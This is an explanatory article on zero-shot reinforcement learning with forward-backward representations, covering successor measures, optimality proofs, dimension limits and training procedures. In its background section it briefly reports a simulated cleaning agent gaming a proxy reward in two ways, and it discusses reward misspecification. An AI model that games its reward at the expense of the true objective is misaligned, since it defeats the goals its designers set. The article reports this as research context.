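# Zero-shot reinforcement learning with forward-backward representations and behavior foundation models

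## Background on reinforcement learning without rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Usually someone writes the reward first, and the agent trains on it for that one task. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns, without any reward, what it can bring about in its environment. When someone then gives it a reward, it acts on that reward immediately. Researchers call such agents behavior foundation models. A prominent method, the forward-backward representation, compresses long-run predictions about the environment into two learned functions. The underlying idea dates from 1993 and is simple enough to work through by hand.

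### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state. For a walking robot, the state is roughly the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent takes an action, such as applying a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state.

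Later rewards count for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that with γ = 0.5 a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.25 after two steps of delay. The Q-function of a policy π for a reward r is the discounted sum of future rewards expected after taking an action a in a state s and then following π:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3) + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

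The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. The value of a state is the expected return when the policy picks the first action too. An agent that knows the Q-function of its current policy can improve on that policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q and then acting greedily on it, repeatedly, until the policy stops improving.

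Estimating Q requires experience. In online training, the agent learns by acting and observing the results, so it can return to situations it predicts badly. In offline training, it learns from a fixed dataset of transitions collected by some other program or person, each recording a state, an action and the next state. If the dataset has no transitions in which the robot is lying on its back, the agent has little basis for learning how to get up. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) chose the offline setting in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* so that they could separate the quality of a learning method from the quality of the exploration that produced its data.

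### The trouble with fixing the reward first

A Q-function combines where the policy leads and how good those places are into a single number for each state and action. This makes it quick to use but hard to change. *Predictive representations*, a review by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), points out that a local change in the environment or the reward has non-local effects on stored values. If the reward moves from one room to the next, the value of every state on the way to either room is wrong. In practice, a new reward function requires training again from scratch with many new reward samples. According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), ordinary offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning also cannot take on a new task without repeating the full training procedure.

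Retraining an agent takes more compute when its designer wants a new behavior, but the need to retrain is more serious when the original reward was wrong. The designer has a true objective in mind and writes a reward as a proxy for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. An agent that optimizes such a proxy hard enough can increase its reward while doing worse on the true objective.

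Designing the reward carefully doesn't remove the problem, since the true reward is in practice "too complex to codify exactly", according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). The problem also arises in simple environments. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a small simulated cleaning agent trained only on a proxy reward found two distinct ways to game it without being prompted. The remedy was constrained training, with a cost signal aimed at the exploits already discovered. There are few other options for a conventional agent, because it learned its policy from the flawed reward and must be retrained before any change to the reward takes effect.

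If the reward is specified only after training, its designer can change it and see the new behavior right away, without retraining the agent, but someone still has to notice that the reward is wrong.

### The successor measure

The way to make a reward replaceable is to store where a policy goes instead of how much it earns. The successor measure does this. For a policy π, a starting state s, a first action a and any set of states X, it is the discounted count of future visits to X:

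$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X) = P_1(X) + \gamma\,P_2(X) + \gamma^2 P_3(X) + \dots$$

Here P₁(X) is the probability that the agent is in X one step after taking action a in state s, P₂(X) is the probability that it is there after two steps, and so on, if it follows π after the first action.

For example, a policy in an environment with three states, A, B and C, might move from A to B, from B to C, and then stay in C forever. If the discount factor is 0.5 and counting starts with the state after A, the single visit to B has weight 1. The visits to C have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The policy never returns to A, so the discounted visits from A are 0 to A, 1 to B and 1 to C. The same calculation starting from B and C fills in the rest of the table.

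| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose B has a reward of 3 and C has a reward of 1. The value of starting in A is then 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4. Adding up the discounted rewards along the path gives the same answer, since B contributes 3 and C contributes 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. If we change B's reward to −3 to make it a place to avoid, the value becomes −3 + 1 = −2. The table stays the same, and we only have to redo the multiplication by the rewards.

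In general, $Q_r^{\pi} = M^{\pi} r$, where $r$ is the list of rewards, one per state. For a fixed policy, the Q-function is therefore linear in the reward. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes this as separating "how the policy moves" from "how much reward the policy gains".

An agent can learn the table from transitions alone, because each state's row can be computed from the next state's row. The row for A is one visit to B, plus half of the row for B: (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 2) = (0, 1, 1). This is a Bellman equation, like the one for Q-functions, but it contains no reward. The agent can therefore learn from every transition it observes, whereas ordinary value learning has nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) counts this among the main attractions of the approach.

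Unlike the states in the three-state example, a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so the chance that it ever returns to one exact configuration is zero, and a table of visits to exact states would be empty. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier therefore count visits to regions of the state space, which is why the result is called a "measure". They also show how to learn it from sampled transitions without waiting for the robot to reach an exact state.

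*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021), which introduced the forward-backward method for arbitrary rewards, counts the current state as well as future ones. Later papers mostly count from the next state, as the example does. Including the current state changes the row for A to (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the original reward then gives 2 instead of 4. When the reward depends only on states, the ranking of actions within a state is the same under both conventions.

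A successor measure belongs to one policy, so an agent can use it to compute that policy's value under any reward, but not to find a better policy. With a reward of −3 in B, an agent that can wait in A for a reward of 0 should do so, since 0 is better than −2, but nothing in the table describes waiting. To handle any reward, an agent needs the successor measures of many policies and a quick way to find the right one. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier describe a trivial but impractical solution, which is to list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. A scalable method has to exploit the overlap between tasks, since learning to go from a to c is related to learning to go from a to b and from b to c. Forward-backward representations do this by factoring the successor measures of a family of policies into two learned functions, F and B.

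### What counts as zero-shot

The usual definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning comes from Touati and colleagues. The agent observes reward-free transitions and computes a compact representation of the environment from them. Given a reward function, it must then use that representation to produce a good policy immediately, "via only elementary computations without any further planning or learning". Ideally, their definition adds, the policy should perform close to an agent trained directly on the same dataset with that task's rewards included. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still quotes this definition as its starting point.

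A user may specify a task's reward as an explicit function, such as 1 at a known goal state and 0 elsewhere, or as a modest set of states with reward labels. Touati and colleagues say that only the first case is truly zero-shot. With reward samples, the method is "few-shot, zero-planning", because the agent sees some data about the task before it acts.

The definition also leaves open how much computation is "elementary". In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) argue for excluding planning and fine-tuning because both produce policies that the learned representation did not already contain. They propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", which requires that the computation needed to obtain a policy not grow with the number of behaviors in the representation. A forward-backward agent meets this standard because it computes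 one task vector, the list of numbers that encodes the objective, and feeds it to the policy. Searching a library of stored policies does not meet it, and they leave such methods in a grey zone. That seems sensible, since the search only selects among behaviors the agent already has. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses "zero-shot" more broadly, to cover agents that face a new environment without practice as well as those that face a new task. The narrower sense, a new reward in the same environment, is the relevant one for forward-backward methods.

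Two older kinds of agent come close to meeting the definition. One uses a world model, a learned simulator of the transitions, which is as independent of the reward as a successor measure. But the agent must plan at test time, simulating trajectories for each new reward before it can act well, and Touati and Ollivier add that accurate long trajectories have proven difficult to synthesize. According to Carvalho and colleagues, planning with a model is slower but more flexible, because given enough time a model can be used to answer almost any question about the future, whereas a stored prediction can be used only for the questions it was built for. If someone blocks a corridor, a world model needs a local correction, while a successor measure goes out of date for every policy that used the corridor.

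Goal-conditioned agents learn in advance how to reach any given state, so they need no planning, but they accept only a goal state as the task. An instruction such as fetching an object while avoiding a certain area cannot be expressed as a goal state, and the agent cannot build it by combining goals. The value stored for each goal assumes a policy devoted to that goal, so the sum of the values for two goals is not the value of any single policy. Visit counts under a fixed policy, however, can be added across states, so a successor measure can handle a reward spread over many states.

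### From the successor representation to behavior foundation models

Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation, a table of discounted visits, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan wanted to improve generalization by giving similar descriptions to states that are followed by similar states, and illustrated this on a navigation task. The table is limited to small environments because it needs an entry for every pair of states.

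Barreto, Dabney and colleagues replaced states with features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If a short list of numbers φ describes what matters at each step, and every reward of interest is a weighted sum of those numbers, φ·w, then the agent needs to predict only the discounted sum of each feature under its policy. These sums are the successor features ψ, and the Q-function is ψ·w. In one of their examples, a producer has a stable production line but the prices of its goods fluctuate, so new prices change only w. To choose actions, the agent keeps the successor features of several trained policies, evaluates all of them under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. With exact predictions, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the collection.

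*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the scheme to deep networks and reported very good policies on unseen tasks almost instantly. Later that year, *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a separate prediction for each policy. Every set of reward weights has a best policy, so the weights can identify that policy, and a single network that takes them as input can make predictions for all of these policies. Forward-backward methods reuse this technique directly.

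The choice of features remained a problem. The agent could not optimize a reward that was not a weighted sum of the features, and in a continuous space it would need infinitely many features to be able to reach any state. In January 2021, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier removed the need for features with successor measures, which predict visits to states directly. Two months later, Touati and Ollivier combined these measures with the policy family of Borsa and colleagues in a method that learns its own features while learning to predict visits. They tested it on mazes, the game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm.

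The term "behavior foundation model" came after the methods it describes. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used forward-backward agents to imitate a demonstration within seconds or minutes, where standard offline methods took hours. They chose the word "behavior" to stress that the model controls an agent in a changing environment, unlike foundation models for images or language. The term has since spread, and in *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately extend it to humanoid controllers that learn from large collections of movement data, many of which train on explicit tracking rewards. In the narrower sense, a behavior foundation model is one policy network, pretrained without task rewards and steered by a task vector. The best-known example is Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni, Touati and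 colleagues built to control a simulated humanoid.

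## How forward and backward representations turn a reward into a policy

The forward-backward representation uses the same task vector z to encode the reward and to select the policy, so it does not need to search through stored policies.

### The two conditions

The method uses a family of policies, with one policy π_z for each vector z of d numbers. The forward representation F(s,a,z) is also a vector of d numbers, and it summarizes where π_z leads after the agent takes action a in state s. The backward representation B(s′), also a vector of d numbers, summarizes how an agent gets to s′. All the policies share B because it does not take z as an input.

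F, B and the policies form a forward-backward representation if two conditions hold for every z:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\, F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. In a continuous space, the first equation holds for small regions around s′ instead of exact states. The inner product F·B is therefore the time the policy spends in s′ divided by how common s′ is in the data, and a large value means that the policy gets from s to s′ easily. If s′ never occurs in the data, the right-hand side is zero whatever F and B are, so they cannot describe a policy that goes there. For this reason, Touati and Ollivier say that the definition only makes sense when the data cover every reachable state.

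The two conditions are circular because F must describe where the policy goes, and F also defines that policy. A solution is a fixed point, a pair F and B whose policies go where F predicts. Di Ventura and colleagues call the training "pseudo reward-free" because the agent receives no reward but must train on task vectors, each of which represents a reward.

### Why the resulting policy is optimal

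When someone supplies a reward r, the agent computes

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,\right]$$

The vector z_r is the average of the backward vectors in the data, weighted by reward. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the two conditions hold, the policy for z_r is optimal for any bounded reward r.

The proof is short. The Q-function of any policy is its visits multiplied by the rewards, so the first condition gives

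$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)\cdot \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$$

This is true for every z, including z_r. The policy with vector z_r has the Q-function F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, and by the second condition it always picks the action that maximizes this Q-function. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own Q-function. Ordinary reinforcement learning stops improving a policy at this point, and such a policy is optimal.

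The formula also works when the two vectors differ, in which case F(s,a,z)·z_r is the value, under reward r, of a policy meant for another task. Since no policy beats the optimal one, the optimal Q-function is the maximum of F(s,a,z)·z_r over all z. When z_r lies outside the range F was trained on, Touati and Ollivier suggest taking this maximum over a limited set of vectors within that range, though they did not need to do so in their experiments.

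The theorem covers only objectives that add up rewards over time. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a counterexample for other objectives, with one state, two actions and the goal of using both actions equally often. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. But a policy that maximizes F·z can pick the same action every time, and F and B can satisfy both conditions exactly even when none of their policies is the best one.

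### A three-state example

The three-state environment from the background section needs one change, since its agent had no choices to make. Suppose that in states A and B the agent can either stay or move on to the next state, while C is a dead end. The discount factor is still 0.5, counting still starts with the next state, and a third of the data falls in each state. (State B has nothing to do with the function B, which always has an argument here: B(s).)

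The simplest backward representation is one-hot, which gives each state its own coordinate: (1,0,0) for state A, (0,1,0) for state B and (0,0,1) for state C. The task vector is then z = r/3. To satisfy the first condition, F must be the successor measure divided by each state's data share of 1/3, which equals three times the successor measure. The 3s cancel in F·z, leaving visits multiplied by rewards, which is the Q-function.

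If the reward is 0 in A, −3 in B and 1 in C, then z = (0, −1, 1/3). The best policy stays in A if it starts there, and moves on if it starts in B.

| State and action | Visits to A, B, C | F | F·z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 2, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A, move on | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 3 | −2 |
| B, stay | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 3 | −2 |
| B, move on | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |

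F·z is largest for staying in state A and for moving on in state B, so choosing the action with the largest F·z gives the same policy that produced the visits. A wrong guess would fail this check. For example, if we had filled in F for a policy that always moves on, F·z in state A would be −1 for staying and −2 for moving on, so the agent would stay, contradicting the policy we assumed.

A different reward needs different entries in F. If the reward is 3 in state B and 1 in state C, z becomes (0, 1, 1/3), and the best policy moves on from A and then stays in B. Moving on from A now leads to 2 discounted visits to B and none to C, for a total discounted reward of 6.

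The same construction works in any finite environment whose data cover every state and action. Touati and Ollivier use it to prove that exact representations exist whenever d is at least the number of state-action pairs. It is useless for building an agent, because filling in F requires already knowing the optimal policy for every reward, and B compresses nothing. A practical agent has to use far fewer dimensions.

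### What happens with too few dimensions

Suppose we cut the backward representation to two dimensions, with (1,0) for state A and (0,1) for both B and C. For a reward of +1 in B and −1 in C, the contributions of B and C to z cancel, so z = (0,0). F·z is then zero for every action, whatever F is, and the agent has no preference. In state B, it should strongly prefer staying, which is worth 2, to moving on, which is worth −2.

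With a reward of 3 in B and 1 in C, the agent does better. It can't distinguish the two states, so it behaves as if each had the average reward of 2. It correctly leaves A, but once in B it rates staying and moving on equally, although staying has a true value of 6 and moving on has a true value of 2.

In both cases the agent optimizes the projected reward, the closest approximation to the given reward, in squared error on the data, that is a weighted sum of the coordinates of B(s). The set of all such weighted sums is the span of B. Touati and Ollivier proved that if F is perfectly trained for a given B, the policy for z_r is exactly optimal for the projected reward r_B. For rewards in the span, r_B equals r and nothing is lost. For other rewards, the loss in value from any starting state is at most

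$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\left|\,r(s)-r_B(s)\,\right|$$

In the example with +1 and −1, the projected reward is zero everywhere and the bound is 2/0.5 × 1 = 4. The agent loses exactly this much in state B if it breaks the tie the wrong way, so the bound can't be tightened in general. The bound is also weak at the discount factors people use for long tasks, since the multiplier is 200 at γ = 0.99.

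Touati and Ollivier saw this blurring in their first experiments. In a gridworld with four rooms, an agent using 25-dimensional representations often stopped next to its goal, and a map of its value estimates was visibly blurrier than with 75 dimensions. Success rates in Ms. Pac-Man and on the simulated robot arm rose with the dimension d, and at the best setting they matched those of agents trained specifically to reach goals.

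They also report that about 100 dimensions were enough to navigate Ms. Pac-Man from raw pixels. B took only the character's position on the screen as input, and the goals were the 148 positions the character could reach, so a one-hot B would have needed only 148 dimensions. F still had to process the full image to predict which positions the character could get to without being caught. The result is therefore better evidence for restricting B's input than for compression. When the designer knows that future rewards will depend only on certain variables, B can take just those variables as input, and the optimality theorem still holds for every reward that depends only on them, linear or not.

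### Why a few dimensions go a long way

Approximating a large matrix with d dimensions loses information. The best approximation in squared error keeps the d patterns that the matrix transmits most strongly, as measured by its singular values, and drops the rest. The loss is small if a few singular values are much larger than the others.

One-step transitions often lack this property. Consider an agent that walks steadily clockwise around a ring of 100 states. Its transition matrix moves every state along by one, so all 100 singular values equal 1, and there is no reason to keep one pattern over another. The successor measure separates the patterns by adding up transitions over many steps. If a reward varies slowly around the ring, it changes little over ten steps and its contributions accumulate, whereas the contributions of a reward that alternates from state to state cancel.

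At γ = 0.99, the singular values of the successor measure are 100 for the constant pattern, about 16 for a single wave around the ring, 1.6 for ten waves and 0.5 for the finest pattern. The constant pattern does not help choose actions. Among the other patterns, the four slowest (one and two waves, each as a sine and a cosine) account for about three quarters of the sum of squared singular values. In the transition matrix, the same four account for 4%.

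Blier and colleagues, who first factored the successor measure into F and B for a single fixed policy, found the same bias. Their factorization captured long-range dependencies and ignored small-scale ones. For many policies at once, Touati and Ollivier have only the intuition, and say they have no rigorous result on which patterns training will select. All the policies share one B, so it can't be the best choice for each of them.

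For some families of tasks, even two dimensions are enough. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of n states where the agent can step left, step right or stay, and its task is to reach a given state. Let B(s) be the point on a circle at the angle of state s, and let F(s,a,z) be the same for the state that action a leads to:

$$B(s) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{n}\right), \qquad F(s,a,z) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi (s+a)}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi (s+a)}{n}\right)$$

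To reach state g, the agent uses z = B(g). F·z is then the cosine of the angle between the agent and the goal after the action, and the best action makes this angle smallest. Two numbers are enough for a ring of any size, and a grid that wraps around in k directions needs 2k.

This falls well short of a full forward-backward representation. The first condition fails because the cosine is negative for half of the ring, so F·B isn't a visit count. The policies are right for any single goal but can be badly wrong for other tasks. If the task is to reach whichever of two opposite states is nearer, the two goal vectors cancel, so z is zero and doesn't favor any action. The number of dimensions an agent needs therefore depends on the tasks as well as on the size of the environment.

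### How many dimensions exact solutions need

Touati and Ollivier showed that an exact solution exists when the number of dimensions, d, equals the number of state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that at least this many dimensions are necessary. Their successor measure counts visits to state-action pairs, including the current pair, which makes it an invertible matrix for any one policy. Its rank therefore equals the number of pairs, while a product of F and B has rank at most d. (Three dimensions were enough for the five state-action pairs above because the rewards depended only on states.) In a continuous space the required dimension is infinite, so no neural network, however large, can represent an exact solution.

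Their second result applies when d is below this threshold, as it is for all agents in practice. Some nonzero reward then gives z = 0, as +1 and −1 did above, and the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. If the true optimal values aren't zero, multiplying the reward by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

This seems to conflict with Touati and Ollivier's earlier result that approximate solutions give approximately optimal policies. They assume that, for every starting state and action, F·B differs from the true ratio of visits to data by at most ε on average over the data. The policy for r then falls short of the optimal value by at most

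$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max|r|$$

There is no contradiction, because this bound also grows with the size of the reward. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies both the error and the bound by 1,000. An "arbitrarily large" error is therefore less serious than it sounds, since scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, and the error for these invisible rewards is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest reward.

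Touati and Ollivier assume a small ε, but the rank argument shows that ε can't reach zero with too few dimensions, no matter how long the agent trains. In the two-dimensional example, a policy that always moves on has ε = 2. The guarantee then limits the loss to at most 12, which is useless because all values lie between −2 and 2.

Touati and Ollivier give a version for continuous spaces. It requires F·B to be accurate only after slight blurring over nearby states, but its bound grows with how steeply the reward changes between states. A finite d can satisfy this requirement closely. If it does, any reward that the agent can't detect must either vary sharply over short distances or be worth little. This is more useful to a designer than knowing only that some bad reward exists. Rewards that change gradually are fairly safe, while rewards that depend on a precise threshold, such as a gripper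 being just closed or just open, are the ones to test.

Zheng and colleagues also require more than is needed for choosing actions, since an agent only has to rank the actions available in the same state. Touati and Ollivier extend the representation by adding a term to F·B that does not depend on the action. This term can have any rank, and the optimality theorem still holds. The dimension requirement remains but is weaker, because the d dimensions only have to capture the differences between actions.

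Even where an exact solution exists, training may not find it. When an algorithm evaluates one fixed policy, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a factor of γ, so repeated application converges to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues proved that the forward-backward version lacks this property. If we rotate F and B together, every inner product F·B stays the same, but F·z changes unless we rotate z as well. Two guesses can therefore predict the same visits but select different policies, and so differ after the next update. This rules out the standard proof of convergence, but Zheng and colleagues leave open whether another proof exists.

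They also trained the method on an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the correct answers. After 100,000 gradient steps, the error in the visit ratios was still about 0.04. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number should leave F unchanged, since the best policy stays the same, but F changed slightly. Despite these errors, the agent behaved almost optimally in this test, with a divergence of only about 0.01 between the learned and optimal policies. A variant that evaluates only the policy that collected the data reached errors below one millionth.

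### The relation to successor features

F is the successor features of B, up to multiplication by a matrix. If we multiply both sides of the first condition by B(s′) and sum over all states, the left side becomes the expected discounted sum of B along the policy's path, which is the successor features of B. The right side becomes F multiplied by the matrix E[BBᵀ], the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the data. Most implementations keep this matrix close to the identity during training, so F is close to the successor features of B. In the one-hot example, F was a rescaled table of visits, which matches the observation by Carvalho and colleagues that successor features with one-hot inputs are the original successor representation.

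The relation doesn't hold in reverse. The definition of successor features does not rule out bad basic features φ. If φ is zero everywhere, its successor features are too, which satisfies the equations but is useless. Setting F and B to zero, by contrast, violates the first condition, because every policy visits some state. Touati and colleagues conclude that the forward-backward method needs no separate rule for choosing features. But they point out that its advantage in covering all rewards is smaller than it looks, since with finite d both methods are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

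*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best d features to choose when the tasks are unknown. It considers three kinds of random task: independent random rewards in every state, a single random goal, and a few rewards of random size and sign scattered over random states. The same features are best for all three. To find them in a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, one adds the successor measure of the policy that collected the data to its time-reversed counterpart and keeps the patterns that the sum amplifies most. These are again slow, long-range patterns. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, and the best features are fine-grained.

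The features in B differ slightly from the optimal ones because F·B approximates the successor measure without the time-reversed part. A popular alternative, the eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian, combines forward and reversed single-step transitions and then finds the patterns that change most slowly. The two methods agree only if the agent can undo any transition in one step, which is never true of a body with momentum. Touati and colleagues compared feature-learning methods and found that forward-backward representations and Laplacian features performed best on average. Ollivier suggests that this is because they come closest to the optimal features.

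Ollivier's result applies to policies that stay close to the one that collected the data, whereas the forward-backward theorem is about fully optimal policies, which may behave very differently. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the best features. The most useful finding for anyone training such an agent may be that, for the random-reward and random-goal tasks, the average squared error in the Bellman equation depends only on the number of independent features. A designer therefore can't use this error to tell good features from bad ones when both sets have the same number of independent features.

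## Training the representations and the policies

A forward-backward agent has three neural networks: F, B and a policy network. Training uses reward-free transitions to adjust all three until they roughly satisfy the two conditions. Most later work modifies the procedure that Touati and colleagues published. That procedure repeats the step below a million times.

### One training step

Each training step uses a random batch of 1,024 transitions from the dataset, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s₁. F·B has to be right for every possible destination, so the step also needs states s′ unrelated to the transition. These are the next states of the other transitions in the batch. Since B doesn't depend on the task, running each network on 1,024 inputs gives about a million pairs to learn from.

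Every transition also gets its own task vector z. Half of these vectors point in random directions, and the other half are B(s) for a random state s in the data, which is the task vector for reaching that state. All of them are scaled to length √d, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

F and B then take a gradient step to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(F,B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')-\gamma\,\bar F(s_1,\pi_z(s_1),z)\cdot \bar B(s')\right)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s_1)\right]$$

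The bars mark target networks, which are slowly changing copies of F and B. The squared term pushes the prediction from s toward γ times the prediction from s₁, for every destination s′. Setting F and B to zero would make this term zero. The subtracted term prevents that solution by lowering the loss when the prediction from s to s₁, the state the agent reached, is high.

The loss comes from the Bellman equation for the successor measure. That equation contains the probability of moving to s′ divided by how common s′ is in the data, a ratio nobody can compute for a robot. But the loss uses only the ratio's average over the data, in which the division cancels and leaves an average over observed next states.

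For a fixed target, the loss is smallest when F·B(s′) equals γ times the target's prediction, plus 1/ρ(s′) if s′ is the state reached next. We can check this on the three-state example, for a policy that moves on from B. The row of F for moving on from B was (0, 0, 6), and multiplying it by γ = 1/2 gives (0, 0, 3). Moving on from A reaches B, which holds a third of the data, so we add 3 to B's entry. The result is (0, 3, 3), the row we found before for moving on from A.

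A separate loss keeps the covariance of B, the matrix E[BBᵀ], near the identity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(B)=\mathbb{E}\left[(B(s)\cdot B(s'))^2-\|B(s)\|^2-\|B(s')\|^2\right]$$

The normalization makes the coordinates of B uncorrelated and equal in size. Without it, B could shrink while F grew, or the reverse, overall or along any single direction, without changing F·B.

The main loss trains F to predict the value of each policy under every reward, although the policy for z only uses F·z. Touati and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss on that one number:

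$$\mathcal{L}'(F)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)\cdot z-B(s_1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}z-\gamma\,\bar F(s_1,\pi_z(s_1),z)\cdot z\right)^2\right]$$

This is the usual loss for learning a Q-function, using the reward that z represents. They give it a weight of 1/d and describe its effect as modest. The version of the algorithm in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* leaves it out.

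The policy is defined as choosing the action with the largest F·z, but when actions are continuous motor torques, it is impossible to search them all. A policy network, also called the actor, is therefore trained by gradient ascent on F·z to output such an action. The actor would also learn to choose actions whose value F overestimates, so Touati and colleagues train two copies of F and have the actor maximize the smaller of their two values. They also use the smaller prediction in the target of the main loss. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models* instead averages the two predictions in that target, because underestimating visits to a state is pessimistic only when the state's reward is positive, and is optimistic when the reward is negative.

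Finally, the target networks move 1% of the way towards the current F and B. If they moved all the way, F's training target would jump with every update.

### Dimension, task vectors and network design

Touati and colleagues tuned these settings by hand on a simulated two-legged walker and reused them for a simulated cheetah and quadruped. They changed some of the settings for the maze.

| Setting | Value |
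|---|---|
| Dimension d | 50 (maze: 100) |
| Discount factor γ | 0.98 (maze: 0.99) |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Gradient steps | 1 million |
| Transitions in the dataset | 5 million (maze: 10 million) |
| Noise added to the actor's actions | standard deviation 0.2, cut off at 0.3 |

Later work used 64 dimensions for similar bodies and 128 for a humanoid. A larger d can express more rewards, but it doesn't always score higher. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the plain method scored 31 with 64 dimensions, 33 with 128 and 30 with 256.

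B is a small network with three hidden layers of 256 units. F is larger, and it processes the pairs (s, a) and (s, z) in separate branches before combining the results. Training became unstable when Touati and colleagues instead fed s, a and z into a single network, or when they gave the second branch z without s.

### A moving target

Training is circular in the same way as the two conditions. Each update of F changes the policy π_z, which appears in the target for F in the loss above. The new policy visits different states, which F must then learn to predict.

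Because of this loop, the standard convergence proof doesn't apply. Zheng and colleagues considered fitting the successor measure with one large network and then factoring it into F and B, but the loop remains because the policy still depends on F.

A developer can test for convergence without knowing the correct solution by comparing the outputs of F for the rewards r and 2r + 1. If the outputs differ, training has not reached an exact solution. If they match, training may still have failed, since a network that ignored z would also produce matching outputs. In implementations that rescale z to a fixed length, the rescaling cancels the doubling, so the test only checks the effect of adding the constant.

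Zheng and colleagues trained the method against exact visit ratios, calculated from the known dynamics of their three-state environment, so target networks and sampling noise cannot explain why it failed this test. The error in the predicted values was only about 0.0001, so the experiment is evidence against exact convergence but provides little information about the quality of the policies.

### One-step forward-backward learning

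Zheng and colleagues remove the loop by learning the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. Their method, one-step FB, requires two changes to the code: F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in the target comes from the dataset instead of the actor. The actor still takes z and learns to maximize F(s,a)·z, with an added term that keeps its actions close to those in the data. Task inference is unchanged.

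In the three-state environment, all of one-step FB's errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, and its invariance error fell to 5 × 10⁻⁹. Zheng and colleagues describe these errors as 100,000 times smaller than those of the standard method. However, they measure each method against its own target, and one-step FB's target is easier because it is the visits of one fixed policy, while the standard method has to predict the visits of the best policy for every reward.

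The drawback is that one-step FB improves on the data-collecting policy only once. It picks the action that would be best if the data-collecting policy took over immediately afterwards. It can therefore undervalue a good state next to a bad one if the data-collecting policy often moves from the first to the second. In our three-state environment, suppose that policy stays or moves on with equal probability, and the reward is 0 in A, 3 in B and −9 in C. The best plan from A is to move to B and stay there, which is worth 6. But the data-collecting policy would soon move from B to C, and it can't leave C. If it takes over after the first action, moving to B is worth −2 and staying in A is worth −2/3, so the one-step agent stays in A and earns nothing. If it started in B, it would correctly stay there.

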